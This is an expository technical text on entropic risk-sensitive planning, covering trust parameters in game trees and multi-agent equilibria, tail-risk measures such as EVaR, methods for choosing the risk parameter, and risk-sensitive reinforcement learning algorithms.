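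The level of caution can also vary while doubt continues. In Hansen and Sargent's *Fragile beliefs and the price of uncertainty* (2010), a consumer uses Bayes' rule to learn about several models of consumption growth, but slants the resulting probabilities pessimistically towards a model with long-lasting risks to growth. The size of the slant depends on past data, so investors require more compensation for risk in bad times than in good ones.

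## How can the parameter express trust in other agents?

A decision tree can give every event in a plan its own parameter, so a planner can be wary of bad luck and still trust a partner. In the trees of Ortega and colleagues, each node, or branching point, s has prior probabilities Q(x|s) for the possible moves x, a reward R(x|s) for each move and a parameter β(s). If move x leads to node sx, the value of s is

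F(s) = (1/β(s)) ln Σ_x Q(x|s) exp( β(s) [R(x|s) + F(sx)] ).

This is the earlier backward recursion with a separate β at each node.

At another agent's node, a strongly negative β(s) makes F(s) close to the value of the worst move that has any prior probability. The planner then assumes the other agent will do as much damage as possible, as in minimax, the usual rule for games like chess. With β(s) = 0, the planner averages over the moves it expects. With a strongly positive β(s), it counts on the other agent to make the best move, as a helper would. At its own nodes, the planner uses the choice parameter α instead of β.

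Suppose a partner will pay the planner either $100 or nothing, the planner initially gives each outcome a 50% chance, and the alternative is a sure $45. The arithmetic is the same as for the coin flip, so relying on the partner is worth $50 at β = 0 and $38 at β = −0.01. The planner relies on the partner only if β is above about −0.004. Trust can also be expressed through the prior, which is the probability the planner assigns to being paid. A planner with β = 0 relies on the partner if that probability is above 45%. The threshold rises to 57% at β = −0.01 and falls to 33% at β = +0.01.

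Separate parameters matter when a plan depends on both luck and the partner's goodwill. Suppose the partner agrees to help with probability 0.5. If the partner helps, the project pays $100 with probability 0.9. Without help it pays nothing.

| β at the partner's node | β at the chance node | Value of the project |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $45.0 |
| 0 | −0.01 | $42.1 |
| −0.01 | 0 | $35.2 |
| +0.01 | −0.01 | $50.7 |

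If the alternative is a sure $40, only the planner in the third row rejects the project. The planner in the last row dislikes chance but still values the project above its average payoff, because it trusts the partner.

### Friends and foes

In a tree, the other agent sees the planner's action before it moves. Ortega and Legg (2018), in *Modeling Friends and Foes*, define friendly and hostile behaviour for cases where both sides move at once but one knows something about the other's habits. They call the other side the environment and judge its attitude by how it reacts to the agent's strategy, meaning the probability with which the agent chooses each action.

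The agent chooses a distribution P(X) over its actions and the environment chooses P(Z) over its own. Each starts from a default, Q(X) or Q(Z). Both affect the same objective:

J = E[U(X, Z)] − (1/α) KL(P(X)‖Q(X)) − (1/β) KL(P(Z)‖Q(Z)),

where U is the agent's payoff. The agent maximises J. The environment also maximises it if β is positive, and minimises it if β is negative. The size of β determines how far the environment can depart from its default. For a fixed strategy on the other side, the best responses are tilted distributions:

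P(x) ∝ Q(x) exp(α E[U(x, Z)]) and P(z) ∝ Q(z) exp(β E[U(X, z)]).

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, and at least one always exists.

Ortega and Legg illustrate this with two-armed bandits, machines with two levers. In each round the bandit secretly puts a reward of 1 behind one lever, by default behind the first with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.6. The agent plays 1,000 rounds. It either flips a fair coin each time or follows a fixed rule, pulling the first lever 500 times and then the second 500 times. Both strategies use each lever about equally often. The best-response formula gives these average rewards:

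| Bandit | β | Coin flips | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Friendly | +1 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Adversarial | −1 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Very adversarial | −2 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

The agent should be predictable when the bandit is friendly, because the bandit can help only if it can predict the agent, and should randomise when the bandit is hostile, because a hostile bandit exploits predictability. Against the bandit with β = −2, a perfectly rational agent pulls the first lever about 40% of the time and averages 0.5. If β is between about −0.4 and zero, the bandit is so weakly hostile that the agent does best by always pulling the second lever. Randomising would not help in a tree, where the other agent sees the action itself.

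In another experiment, Ortega and Legg used four arms with roughly normal payoffs. The means rose in equal steps from −0.2 to 0.2 while the standard deviations fell from 2 to 1, so the arm with the best average was also the safest. They made the agent highly rational (α = 30) and varied β from −3 to 3. When β was near zero, the agent mostly chose the arm with the best average. It spread its choices over several arms when the environment was hostile, but chose a single arm when the environment was friendly, switching to arms with higher variance as β rose.

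The normal case explains both effects. If the payoffs are independent and exactly normal, and a perfectly rational agent chooses arm i with probability p_i, its value is

Σ p_i μ_i + (β/2) Σ p_i² σ_i².

For positive β, the second term rewards concentrating on a high-variance arm, because the environment can shift a wide distribution upwards with less relative entropy. By this formula, the arm with the worst average and the highest variance is the best choice when β exceeds about 0.27. For negative β, the same term penalises concentration, much as an investor's aversion to variance favours a mixed portfolio. At β = −2, the agent chooses the four arms about 8%, 14%, 26% and 52% of the time, and the safest arm is the most likely choice.

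### Trust in a stag hunt

The choice between the sure $45 and the partner is one player's decision in a stag hunt, a standard game about cooperation. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Hunting the stag together and hunting hares separately are both stable outcomes, since each hunter does best by matching what they expect the other to do.

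The parameter can determine which outcome the hunters reach. If a stag is worth $100 to each hunter and a hare $45, a hunter with β = +0.01 cooperates when it thinks the other's chance of cooperating is above 33%, while one with β = −0.01 needs that chance to be above 57%. If both hunters initially estimate the chance at 50%, two trusting hunters cooperate from the start and raise their estimates after each success, while two distrustful hunters never try to cooperate.

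Grau-Moya, Hez and colleagues (2013) studied this situation in *The Effect of Model Uncertainty on Cooperation in Sensorimotor Interactions*. In their simulations, players who allowed for optimistic errors in their model of the other player were much more likely to end up cooperating. People also played against a virtual player in virtual reality, where the payoffs were forces that resisted their movements. They changed how much they cooperated depending on the virtual player's risk parameter, and their first moves already showed risk-sensitive biases. The experiment supports a link between this kind of trust and cooperation, but because its payoffs were forces, it doesn't provide a value of β that could be applied to money.

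### Equilibria between cautious players

Game theory derives a planner's prior for another agent's move from that agent's own payoffs, usually through a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. But people often don't play Nash equilibria in experiments, and nobody knows an efficient way to compute one in general, even for two players.

Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, propose a different solution, the risk-averse quantal response equilibrium. Each player has an imagined opponent that changes the other player's strategy π₂ to some p, with a penalty of 1/τ per unit of relative entropy. Here τ is −β. Player 1 chooses its own strategy π₁ to maximise

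min over p of { E[R₁] + (1/τ₁) KL(p‖π₂) } − ε₁ν(π₁),

where the expected reward E[R₁] assumes that the actions come from π₁ and p. The last term makes the player imperfectly rational. The function ν penalises strategies that put too little probability on some action, so a larger ε₁ means more mistakes. "Quantal response" is the economists' name for a choice rule of this kind, in which better actions are more likely but not certain.

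The player is averse only to the other side's randomness and takes a plain average over its own. If players were also averse to their own randomness, an equilibrium might not exist.

Mazumdar and colleagues turn the two-player game into a game of four by treating each imagined opponent as a player. They then use no-regret learning, in which each player adjusts its strategy over many rounds until no fixed strategy would have done noticeably better in hindsight. The averages of the real players' strategies form an equilibrium of the original game if

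ε₁τ₁ × ε₂τ₂ ≥ 1.

This holds for the entropic measure when ν is minus the sum of the logarithms of the action probabilities. The payoffs don't appear in the condition, so the same condition works for every two-player game with finitely many actions. The method also extends to games with more players, under stricter conditions, and to games with a fixed number of steps.

Two extreme cases help explain why the condition works. If τ is very large, a player guards against the worst case and ignores what the other is likely to do. If ε is very large, a player chooses almost the same mix of actions whatever happens. In both cases each player's choice hardly depends on the other's, so there is little left to compute. *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (Zhang and Mazumdar, 2026) relaxes the condition considerably, proving that the equilibrium is unique if 16ε₁τ₁ε₂τ₂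 is above 1.

Even the relaxed condition requires strong risk aversion from players who rarely make mistakes. Suppose both have ε = 0.01, so that each picks the worse of two actions about 1% of the time when the difference in payoff is 1. Then τ must be above 25, and a player with τ that high values an even chance of 1 or nothing at less than 0.028. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary. In Zhang and Mazumdar's experiments, mild risk aversion made learning more stable even in some cases that did not meet it.

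To see whether the model could describe people, Mazumdar and colleagues looked at 13 two-player games from earlier laboratory studies. For each game, they found parameters that satisfy the original condition and reproduce people's average play to within 1%. This shows that the condition doesn't exclude realistic behaviour, but it is weak evidence for the model, because each game has two actions per player, so average play is only two numbers, which the model fits with four parameters.

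They also tested a game on a six-by-six grid, in which two agents walk to their goals past a cliff. Each agent moves in its intended direction with probability 0.9, or 0.5 when the two are close together. With one set of parameters, the second agent avoided the first so thoroughly that it never reached its goal. With less risk aversion, both reached their goals along a riskier route, and one waited in a corner for the other to pass.

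Later work extends the approach to games without a fixed end. *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (Zhang and Mazumdar, 2025) gives a learning method that converges if the discount factor is not too close to one. Their 2026 paper adds a method that learns from experience without a separate routine for solving each stage of the game. In a test where two agents chase a third, this method had an average reward of 36.7 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 2.7. MAPPO, a standard risk-neutral method, averaged 35.5 with a standard deviation of 4.9. The main benefit was consistency between runs, since the average reward was only slightly higher.

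### When distrust increases effort

Distrust prevents cooperation in the stag hunt, but in other games it can make players contribute more. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, give the example of two robots pushing an object towards a target. The best total force is ā. Both robots lose half the squared difference between the total force and ā, and each also loses half the square of its own force. In equilibrium, each robot's average force is

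ā / (3 − τε).

Without risk aversion, each robot pushes with a force of ā/3, so together they fall short by a third. A risk-averse robot pushes harder in case its partner pushes less. At τε = 0.5, each pushes with 0.4ā, which is the best symmetric outcome for both. Some distrust therefore makes both robots better off, but beyond this point the extra effort outweighs the benefit.

Qu and colleagues also study free-riding, where one player leaves the work to the other. In their example, both players receive 1 if at least one works, and a player who works loses 0.4. A player with β = 0 works only if it thinks the other's chance of working is below 60%. At β = −2, this threshold rises to about 81%. With enough risk aversion on both sides, the equilibria in which one player does most of the work disappear.

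The results differ because the players' efforts combine in different ways. In the stag hunt, a hunter's effort is worthless if the other hunter doesn't turn up, so a distrustful hunter withdraws. In the other two games, one player's effort can replace the other's, so a distrustful player works harder.

To apply the idea to larger problems, Qu and colleagues train each agent with an adversary that takes the partner's place and tries to lower the agent's reward, but is penalised for departing from the partner's actual behaviour. In a simplified version of the cooking game *Overcooked*, standard training always produced pairs in which one agent stood still while the other did the work. Two idle agents did badly when paired together. Agents trained with the adversary shared the work and did well with new partners. In a chasing game, they did slightly worse than standard agents with their training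 partners but better with unfamiliar ones.

Qu and colleagues ran a small test in which two language models discussed school mathematics problems over three rounds. They trained models of different sizes, paired them up, and counted a problem as solved only if both gave the right answer. Accuracy was higher with the adversary in all six pairings. The largest improvement was from 71% to 85% and the smallest from about 61% to 62%.

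### The same choices with the opposite sign

An observer who sees only how a planner expects others to behave, and how it values the result, cannot tell whether it is trusting. Ortega and colleagues prove that one can replace β at a node with any other nonzero parameter β′ by changing the payoffs. If C is the node's certainty equivalent and U(x) the old payoff of move x, the new payoff V(x) satisfies

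V(x) − C = (β/β′) × (U(x) − C).

The product of the parameter and the distance from C stays the same for every move, so the tilted distribution and the certainty equivalent also stay the same.

At β = −0.01, the partner who pays $100 or nothing has a certainty equivalent of $37.99 and a 27% tilted probability of paying $100. If β changes to +0.01 and both payoffs are reflected around $37.99, the node's value and each move's tilted probability stay the same. The move that paid $100 now costs the planner $24.02, and the move that paid nothing now pays $75.98, so the planner trusts this new partner to choose the better move with probability 73%.

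The result extends to whole trees by changing the parameter at the root, splitting each branch's payoff into an immediate reward and a remainder, and repeating at the next node. A cautious planner facing a hostile environment therefore has a counterpart that chooses a harmful action, hoping the environment will save it.

An observer who knows what the payoffs are worth to the planner can rule out such counterparts by changing the payoffs. If the partner's payment rises from $100 to $200, the distrustful planner's value rises to $56.62. To match this, the trusting version must raise the value it assigns to the move that pays nothing from $75.98 to $113.24, although that move has not changed. If receiving nothing is always worth the same to the planner, the observer can rule out the trusting version.

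Ortega and Legg instead suggest testing the other agent by holding the planning agent's action fixed, varying the strategy behind it, and checking whether the response changes. If the environment is indifferent, the response will stay the same. In the bandit example, the coin flips and the fixed rule chose each lever about equally often, but their average rewards differed whenever the bandit was friendly or hostile.

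### The other agent's own goals

β describes how another agent's behaviour relates to the planner's payoff, and many agents care little about that payoff either way. A shopkeeper serves customers to earn money, so a customer can rely on the service without assuming any special goodwill.

Suppose helping the planner costs the partner $5 in effort, and the planner offers $10 in return. A self-interested partner will accept, which leaves the planner with a reliable $90. But in a tree with β = −0.01 and even prior odds, the offer changes only the planner's payoff from being helped, which falls from $100 to $90. The value of relying on the partner drops from $38.0 to $35.2, and the tilted probability of help rises only from 27% to 29%, so the planner concludes that the offer is a waste of money. To account for the incentive's benefit, the planner would have to change the prior, and β does not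 specify how.

Mazumdar and colleagues' equilibria partly solve this problem, because both players' payoffs determine the strategies and the risk parameter accounts only for possible departures from them. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) similarly describes risk aversion in games as protection against misjudging an opponent. This approach separates what a planner thinks the other agent wants from how much it trusts that judgement, but the planner must know the other agent's payoffs.

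### Trust that changes with experience

People usually come to trust a partner who keeps their promises, but a fixed β does not change with evidence. Even if the planner updates its prior for the partner's behaviour, a negative β at the partner's node still lowers the value of relying on the partner, just as it lowered the value of draws from an urn known to be good.

One remedy is for the agent to learn its partner's attitude. Ortega and Legg note that their best-response formula gives the probability of each reaction for any β, so an agent can use Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about β after every round. It can then draw a value of β from those beliefs and play the best response to it, a method called Thompson sampling. This assumes that the partner's attitude stays the same while the agent learns.

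In *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) model trust as something that can change. Their trust-POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the planner has to infer the part of the state it cannot see. Here, the hidden part is how much a person trusts the robot. The robot estimates this trust from the person's behaviour, predicts how its own successes and failures will change it, and chooses actions for their long-term effect on the team.

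The task was to clear a table, and the person could step in when the robot reached for an object. A robot that starts with unbreakable bottles can build up trust before it tries a wine glass. This kind of planning is impossible with a fixed β, because no action can change the parameter. Another difference is that the robot reasons about how much the person trusts it, rather than how much it trusts the person. Experiments with 201 participants in simulation and 20 with a real robot found that the model improved the team's performance. The results also suggested that maximising trust would not necessarily improve performance, and someone who trusts a robot too much may fail to stop it from dropping the glass.

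## How does the parameter relate to tail-risk measures, and how can a value be chosen?

Few people can say whether their β should be −0.01 or −0.02 per dollar. Regulators and engineers usually describe their tolerance for risk in terms of bad outcomes instead. For an uncertain return X, where higher is better, the common measures are:

- **Threshold probability.** The chance Pr(X ≤ T) that the return is no higher than a chosen level T.
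- **Value at risk (VaR).** The smallest x for which Pr(X ≤ x) is at least p, where the tail level p is a small probability such as 5%.
- **Conditional value at risk (CVaR).** The average of the worst fraction p of outcomes.

Suppose the return is normal with a mean of $50 and a standard deviation of $10. At p = 5%, VaR is 50 − 1.645 × 10, or about $33.6, and CVaR is $29.4. The probability of a return below the threshold T = $30 is 2.3%. Finance texts often apply these measures to losses, which reverses the signs. Many papers also state the confidence level 1 − p instead of p, so a 95% VaR may be the same as a 5% VaR.

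### Convexity and coherence

Convex risk measures never penalise diversification. Coherent ones also have positive homogeneity, which means the capital requirement grows in proportion to the position. VaR is not convex. For example, suppose two independent loans each have a 3% chance of losing $100 and otherwise no gain or loss. At p = 5%, the VaR of either loan is zero because the chance of a loss is below 5%. Holding half of each loan gives a 5.9% chance of losing at least $50, so diversifying lowers VaR to −$50. CVaR is coherent, and it improves from −$60 for one loan to about −$51 for the mixture.

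The entropic measure is convex but not positively homogeneous. A planner with β = −0.01 values an even bet to win $20 or lose $10 at $3.88 and accepts it, but refuses the same bet at ten times the stakes. Hau and colleagues call this dependence on scale undesirable. But a firm that can afford to lose $10 may not survive losing $10 million, and Föllmer and Weber find coherence less compelling for finance than convexity because coherence requires any multiple of an acceptable position to be acceptable too.

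### From Chernoff's bound to entropic value at risk

The exponential average limits how likely a bad outcome can be. For negative β, exp(β(X − T)) is at least 1 whenever X ≤ T, and it is positive otherwise. Its average is therefore at least as large as the probability that X ≤ T:

Pr(X ≤ T) ≤ E[exp(β(X − T))] = exp(−|β|(C_β(X) − T)).

This is Chernoff's bound. It holds for every negative β, so one can pick the β that makes it tightest. For the normal return and T = $30, the tightest bound is exp(−2), or 13.5%, at β = −0.2. The true probability is 2.3%, so the bound is loose.

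To start from a tail level instead, set the right-hand side equal to p and solve for T:

T = C_β(X) − θ ln(1/p), with θ = 1/|β|.

The return is at or below this T with probability at most p. Each β gives a different T, and the highest one is the entropic value at risk, or EVaR:

EVaR_p(X) = max over β < 0 of { C_β(X) − θ ln(1/p) }.

*Entropic Value-at-Risk* (Ahmadi-Javid, 2012) introduced the measure and showed that it can be used to efficiently solve a broad class of optimisation problems that are intractable with CVaR. The user chooses p, and the maximisation finds β.

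For the normal return, C_β is 50 − 50|β|, and ln(1/0.05) is about 3.00, so the planner maximises 50 − 50|β| − 3.00/|β|. The maximum is at |β| = √(3.00/50), or about 0.245, where each of the two subtracted terms is $12.2 and EVaR is $25.5. The table repeats the calculation for other tail levels.

| Tail level p | VaR | CVaR | EVaR | β at the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $37.2 | $32.4 | $28.5 | −0.215 |
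| 5% | $33.6 | $29.4 | $25.5 | −0.245 |
| 1% | $26.7 | $23.3 | $19.7 | −0.303 |

For a normally distributed return, β is −√(2 ln(1/p)) divided by the standard deviation, where p is the tail level. Doubling the standard deviation halves |β|, so a given tail level determines β only once the distribution is known.

EVaR has the same formula as the earlier worst average payoff when an imagined opponent may change the odds by at most η = ln(1/p) units of relative entropy. This explains why EVaR is never above CVaR. For a continuous return, an opponent who kept only the worst 5% of outcomes would use exactly ln 20 units and bring the average down to CVaR. EVaR also allows any other change of that size, and some are worse for the planner. EVaR is therefore a cautious stand-in for the other two measures. In the normal case, the opponent shifts the whole distribution down by $24.5, and the chance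 of a return below the resulting EVaR of $25.5 is only about 0.7%, not 5%. Hau and colleagues report that EVaR is often close to CVaR but know of no systematic analysis of the error.

Unlike C_β with a fixed β, EVaR is coherent, because the opponent's limit doesn't depend on the stakes. One odd result is that at p = 5%, all three tail measures value the coin flip that pays $100 or nothing at zero, and a planner using any of them refuses every 50-50 bet that could lose even one cent. But EVaR gives more sensible values for repeated bets. It values one of Samuelson's bets, an even chance to win $200 or lose $100, at −$100, but a hundred independent ones together at about $1,350. The planner with β = −0.01 would pay to avoid all hundred.

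### Planning for a tail level

A planner cannot usually maximise a tail measure by working backwards, because the best action depends on what it has already earned. Suppose it needs a total of at least $100 and has one choice left, between a sure $40 and the coin flip. If it has already earned $60, it should take the sure $40, but if it has earned only $20, it needs the flip to have any chance of reaching $100. It must therefore keep track of its running total, like the planner with logarithmic utility.

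EVaR avoids this difficulty because the planner can maximise over policies and β in either order. It can fix β, find the best policy for C_β by the usual backward recursion, subtract θ ln(1/p) from that policy's value, and repeat for other values of β. The policy with the highest result is optimal for EVaR and depends only on the state and the time step. Without discounting, one fixed policy is again enough if the task is certain to end, as Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024) show in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*.

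Hau and colleagues search a grid of β values because the result can have several local peaks as β varies, and a hill-climbing search could stop at the wrong one. Along the grid, θ falls in equal steps of δ/ln(1/p), where δ is the error the user will accept, so the deduction θ ln(1/p) changes by exactly δ between neighbouring points. If the best β lies between two points, moving to the one closer to zero raises C_β and adds at most δ to the deduction, so the planner loses no more than δ.

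The grid of β values starts where C_β is within δ of the mean for every policy and ends where the whole deduction is only δ. If returns span $100 and p is 5%, keeping the error to at most $5 requires about 150 values of β. Halving that error limit roughly quadruples the number of values.

Hau and colleagues typically needed 20 to 50 values of the parameter in their experiments. They scored planners on five standard tasks by EVaR at p = 10%. The grid method scored 5.34 on a gambling task, against 2.29 for a risk-neutral planner, and 67.4 against 40.6 on one of two inventory tasks. On the other three tasks, the two scored within about 3% of each other. The grid method took one to seven seconds per task, while a method for CVaR that tracks past rewards took 15 seconds to 13 minutes.

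The experiments also included a planner with a fixed β of −0.5. Hau and colleagues chose this value arbitrarily because they knew of no general way to match β to a tail level in advance. The planner did almost as well as the grid on the gambling task, scoring 5.19, but the same β was far too cautious for a task about swimming up a river, where it scored 217 against the grid's 303.

### A list of every optimal policy

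Solving for each β on a grid repeats a lot of work, because neighbouring values often lead to the same policy. Marthe and colleagues prove that in a task with a fixed number of steps, the optimal policy is piecewise constant in β, changing only at a finite number of breakpoints. This is because, for a policy with return R, E[exp(βR)] is a finite sum of exponentials in β. Two different sums of this kind can be equal at only finitely many points, and there are finitely many policies to compare.

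The earlier machine, which earns $30 a day run gently or $50 run hard with a 35% chance of breaking, shows what such a list looks like. For all β at or below zero, only two policies are ever optimal over the three days:

| Range of β | Days 1, 2 and 3 | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Above −0.0085 | Gently, hard, hard | $130 with probability 65%, otherwise $80 |
| Below −0.0085 | Gently, gently, hard | $110 for certain |

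The owner can now compare the two policies' returns by any measure. The second policy has the higher CVaR at 5%, $110 against $80. If the owner must earn more than $120 to pay a debt, the first policy is better, because it succeeds 65% of the time and the second never does. An owner who needs more than $140 should run the machine hard every day, which pays $150 with probability 42%. That policy is not on the list, and finding it requires a positive β.

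Marthe and colleagues' algorithm, DOLFIN, builds the list from the last step backwards. It starts with one interval of β values and stores the distribution of future returns for each state. At each earlier step it does the following for every state and interval:

1. It combines the immediate reward with the stored distributions to get the distribution of returns for each action.
2. It finds the values of β in the interval at which the best action changes.
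3. It splits the interval there and stores the best action's distribution for each part.

A routine called FindBreaks does the second task, skipping ranges of β where the optimal policy cannot change. C_β differs from the mean by at most |β|/8 times the squared range of the return. On day 2 of the machine example, running the machine hard is $2.5 better at β = 0, and the returns from that day on span $50. The best action therefore cannot change until |β| reaches 8 × 2.5/50², or 0.008. FindBreaks can go straight to −0.008, just short of the breakpoint at −0.0085. Similar bounds apply away from zero. Near a breakpoint the safe jumps become tiny, so the routine switches to a fixed minimum step. It can miss a policy that is optimal only over an interval shorter than this step.

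The number of breakpoints could grow exponentially with the size of the task, but it was small in practice. In random single-step problems with 5 to 50 actions, the average was between one and three.

### The inventory experiment

Marthe and colleagues tested the list on a shop that can store ten items and trades for ten periods. Demand is random, each sale earns 4, storing an item costs 1, and an order costs 3 plus 2 per item. The list contained 20 policies, and for each measure the planner picked the one that scored best. The table compares this choice with the policy with the best Chernoff bound or EVaR, the risk-neutral policy, and the true optimum where the paper gives one. The first two rows give the probability, per million runs, that the return is no higher than a fraction of the best possible mean.

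| Measure | Best on the list | Best bound or EVaR | Risk-neutral | True optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most ¼ of the mean, per million | 12.6 | 23.3 | 111 | 0.63 |
| At most ½ of the mean, per million | 3,260 | 3,280 | 5,730 | 785 |
| 5% CVaR | 32.54 | 32.28 | 31.45 | – |
| 5% VaR | 37 | 36 | 36 | – |

Choosing from the list of policies made a severe shortfall almost nine times less likely than under the risk-neutral policy, but improved CVaR by only about 3%. Choosing by the measure itself also worked better than optimising the bound, because the policy with the best bound may not have the lowest probability of a shortfall. A planner that applied the chosen measure recursively did worse than the risk-neutral one, with a CVaR of 30.00 and 1,540 severe shortfalls per million.

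Even the best policy on the list was 20 times as likely as the true optimum to end with a severe shortfall. The true optimum depends on the profit so far, so a shop that has already passed the threshold can stop taking chances, while one that is far behind can order more. The policies on the list depend only on the current stock and the period, and in this task two runs with the same stock can have very different profits.

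The gap disappeared in Marthe and colleagues' other test, in which an agent walks to a goal past a cliff. The agent receives a reward only when it reaches the goal or falls, so there is little past reward to remember. The best policy on the list matched the true optimum, with a 3.72% chance of falling, compared with 4.50% for the risk-neutral policy.

Hau and colleagues' grid has a guarantee for EVaR, but the planner must build a new grid for each tail level. One run of DOLFIN covers every tail level and threshold. On the inventory task, FindBreaks needed up to 15 times fewer evaluations than an evenly spaced grid of the same precision. Neither method guarantees a policy whose VaR, CVaR or threshold probability is close to the best possible.

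### Choosing β

If a regulator or safety standard already specifies a tail level, that level is the natural starting point, and the planner then adjusts β to the task. Hau, Petrik and colleagues (2022), in *RASR*, tested this at p = 1% on tasks with uncertain transition probabilities. Their planner scored 50 where small errors in the probabilities mattered a lot, compared with 7 for a risk-neutral planner. Where large errors mattered little, it scored −7,020, close to the risk-neutral −7,259, while four other cautious methods scored below −8,600. The comparison favours their planner because the scores are values of EVaR, which it maximises, but the result does show that its caution adapts to the task.

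This approach assumes that the model describes rare outcomes accurately, since they determine the answer. It also assumes that the spread of this return is what matters, however small it is compared with the owner's wealth. For the normal return, a 5% tail level gives β = −0.245, which puts C_β $12.2 below the mean. But someone with ample savings might pay less than a dollar to avoid the same risk.

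Asking people to choose between gambles measures their attitude to money directly. Decision Science News' *Risk tolerance* passes on a one-question method from the decision analyst Bob Clemen: what is the largest x for which you would accept an even bet to win x or lose x/2? At that x, an exponential planner is indifferent, so

0.5 exp(−ax) + 0.5 exp(ax/2) = 1,

which gives a = 0.96/x. Someone who answers $100 has β of about −0.0096 and would pay 48 cents to avoid the risk in the normal return. Decision analysts call 1/a the risk tolerance, so the answer x is itself a good estimate of it.

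*Interpretation of the Risk Tolerance Coefficient in Terms of Maximum Acceptable Loss* derives the risk tolerance from losses instead. The paper's example is a group of projects with a 1 in 20 chance of total loss. If L is the largest loss the decision maker would accept at those odds, however large the possible gain, the risk tolerance is L/3. The 3 is ln 20, rounded, which also appears in EVaR at p = 5%. A chance q of losing L contributes −q exp(aL) to expected utility. No gain can raise the contribution of the other outcomes above zero, and refusing gives −1, so the planner must refuse once aL exceeds ln(1/q).

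The decision analyst Ronald Howard interviewed top executives and found that their risk tolerance was typically about one-sixth of the book value of their firm's equity (Smith, 2004, *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes*). A firm with $600 million of equity would then have β = −0.01 per million dollars. This ratio reflects what executives say, which may not be what shareholders would want.

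All these questions assume that people answer accurately and that one exponential function fits their preferences at every scale. Asking two of the questions helps check these assumptions. A person who answers x = $100 to Clemen's question should answer L of about $311 to the question about losses. If the answers are far from this ratio, no single β describes the person, and asking about gambles as large as those the planner will face is safer. When β represents distrust of a model, detection-error probabilities are an alternative to questions about gambles.

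A sweep over β requires neither choosing a tail level nor asking the questions. The planner computes the list of optimal policies, and someone compares their returns and picks one. That person doesn't need exponential preferences or even a consistent rule, but must trust the model's predicted returns and be able to compare them. The sweep also shows how precisely β needs to be chosen. In the machine example, β = −0.01 and β = −0.1 lead to the same policy, so there is no need to decide between them. However, the choice applies only to the task at hand. If a β of −0.02 produced a good policy for one shop, that is little evidence that it will do so for the next, whereas a β based on the owner's attitude to money can carry over to other decisions with similar stakes.

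## How can an agent learn a risk-sensitive policy, and what does it cost?

An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities has to learn from experience, as in reinforcement learning. A risk-neutral agent can estimate an action's value from each observed transition by adding the reward to the value of the next state, and averaging these estimates gives the correct value. Averaging them doesn't work for C_β because the logarithm is outside the average.

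Suppose an agent with β = −0.01 estimates C_β for the coin flip that pays $100 or nothing. The true value is $38.0. The estimate from a single flip with result x is (1/β) ln exp(βx) = x, which is either $0 or $100 and averages $50, the risk-neutral value. Estimates from two flips average $44.0, and estimates from ten flips average $39.1. If the agent averages single-flip estimates, the result approaches $50 instead of $38.0, however much data it collects.

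The agent can avoid the bias by learning the average of exp(βX) and taking the logarithm only at the end. Each flip then contributes either 1 or 0.368, and the running average approaches 0.684. In a task with many steps, the agent can learn W = exp(βV) in the same way, using the multiplicative form of the Bellman recursion.

However, the exponentials easily overflow or round to zero. In CartPole, a standard test in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, every step earns a reward of 1. After 100 steps at β = 1, exp(βR) is about 10⁴³, which exceeds the maximum of about 3 × 10³⁸ in the 32-bit format that neural networks often use.

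### Q-learning

Q-learning keeps a table Q(s, a) of the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After each transition to a state s′, a risk-neutral agent moves Q(s, a) a small step towards r + γV(s′), where V(s′) is the highest Q-value in s′. In 2002, Vivek Borkar published a version for exponential objectives in tasks that never end and have no discounting.

Thoppe and colleagues give two versions for the recursive discounted objective with negative β. The first keeps a second table, g, for the average inside the logarithm, and repeats two updates:

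1. Move g(s, a) towards exp(β(r/γ + V(s′))).
2. Move Q(s, a) towards (γ/β) ln g(s, a), by a much smaller step.

Because Q changes slowly, g has time to settle near the correct average. The second version needs only one table, x(s, a) = exp(βQ(s, a)/γ), and moves each entry towards

exp(βr/γ) × (min over a′ of x(s′, a′))^γ.

The minimum selects the best action because β is negative. The average over next states is now outermost, so a single transition gives an unbiased estimate.

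The update to x must be additive. Thoppe and colleagues point out that a multiplicative update averages the logarithms of the samples. In terms of Q, this is ordinary risk-neutral Q-learning.

Both versions converge to the correct values if the agent keeps visiting every state and trying every action there, and if its learning steps shrink at a suitable rate. With samples from a simulator, the first version's error falls almost as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of updates. A similar rate has been proved for the second version only in a simplified case with a single unknown number.

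These guarantees hold in the long run, but early estimates can be badly wrong. In their example, an action has a 1% chance of leading to permanent losses. At β = −0.1, that bad outcome has a weight of exp(10), about 22,000, compared with 1 for staying in the safe state. An agent that tries the action 100 times has a 37% chance of never seeing the bad outcome. If it never does, a planner relying on those trials would value the action at 10, when its true value is −47.6.

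### Policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy's parameters directly, making the choices from good runs more likely. To maximise C_β of the return R, Nass and colleagues average the following over runs:

(1/β) exp(β(R − C_β)) × ∇ ln π.

Here, ∇ ln π is the change in the parameters that most increases the probability of the run's choices. The exponential factor equals the run's tilted probability divided by its original probability. For the coin flip at β = −0.01, this factor is 0.731/0.5 = 1.46 for winning nothing and 0.54 for winning $100.

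Multiplying by 1/β = −100 gives weights of −146 and −54. Adding 100 to both gives −46 and +46 and leaves the average update unchanged, because ∇ ln π averages to zero over runs. A risk-neutral agent that compares each return with the average would use −50 and +50. The two methods agree in the limit as β approaches zero. In practice, leaving out the added constant makes updates from a finite sample noisier, especially near β = 0, where 1/β is very large.

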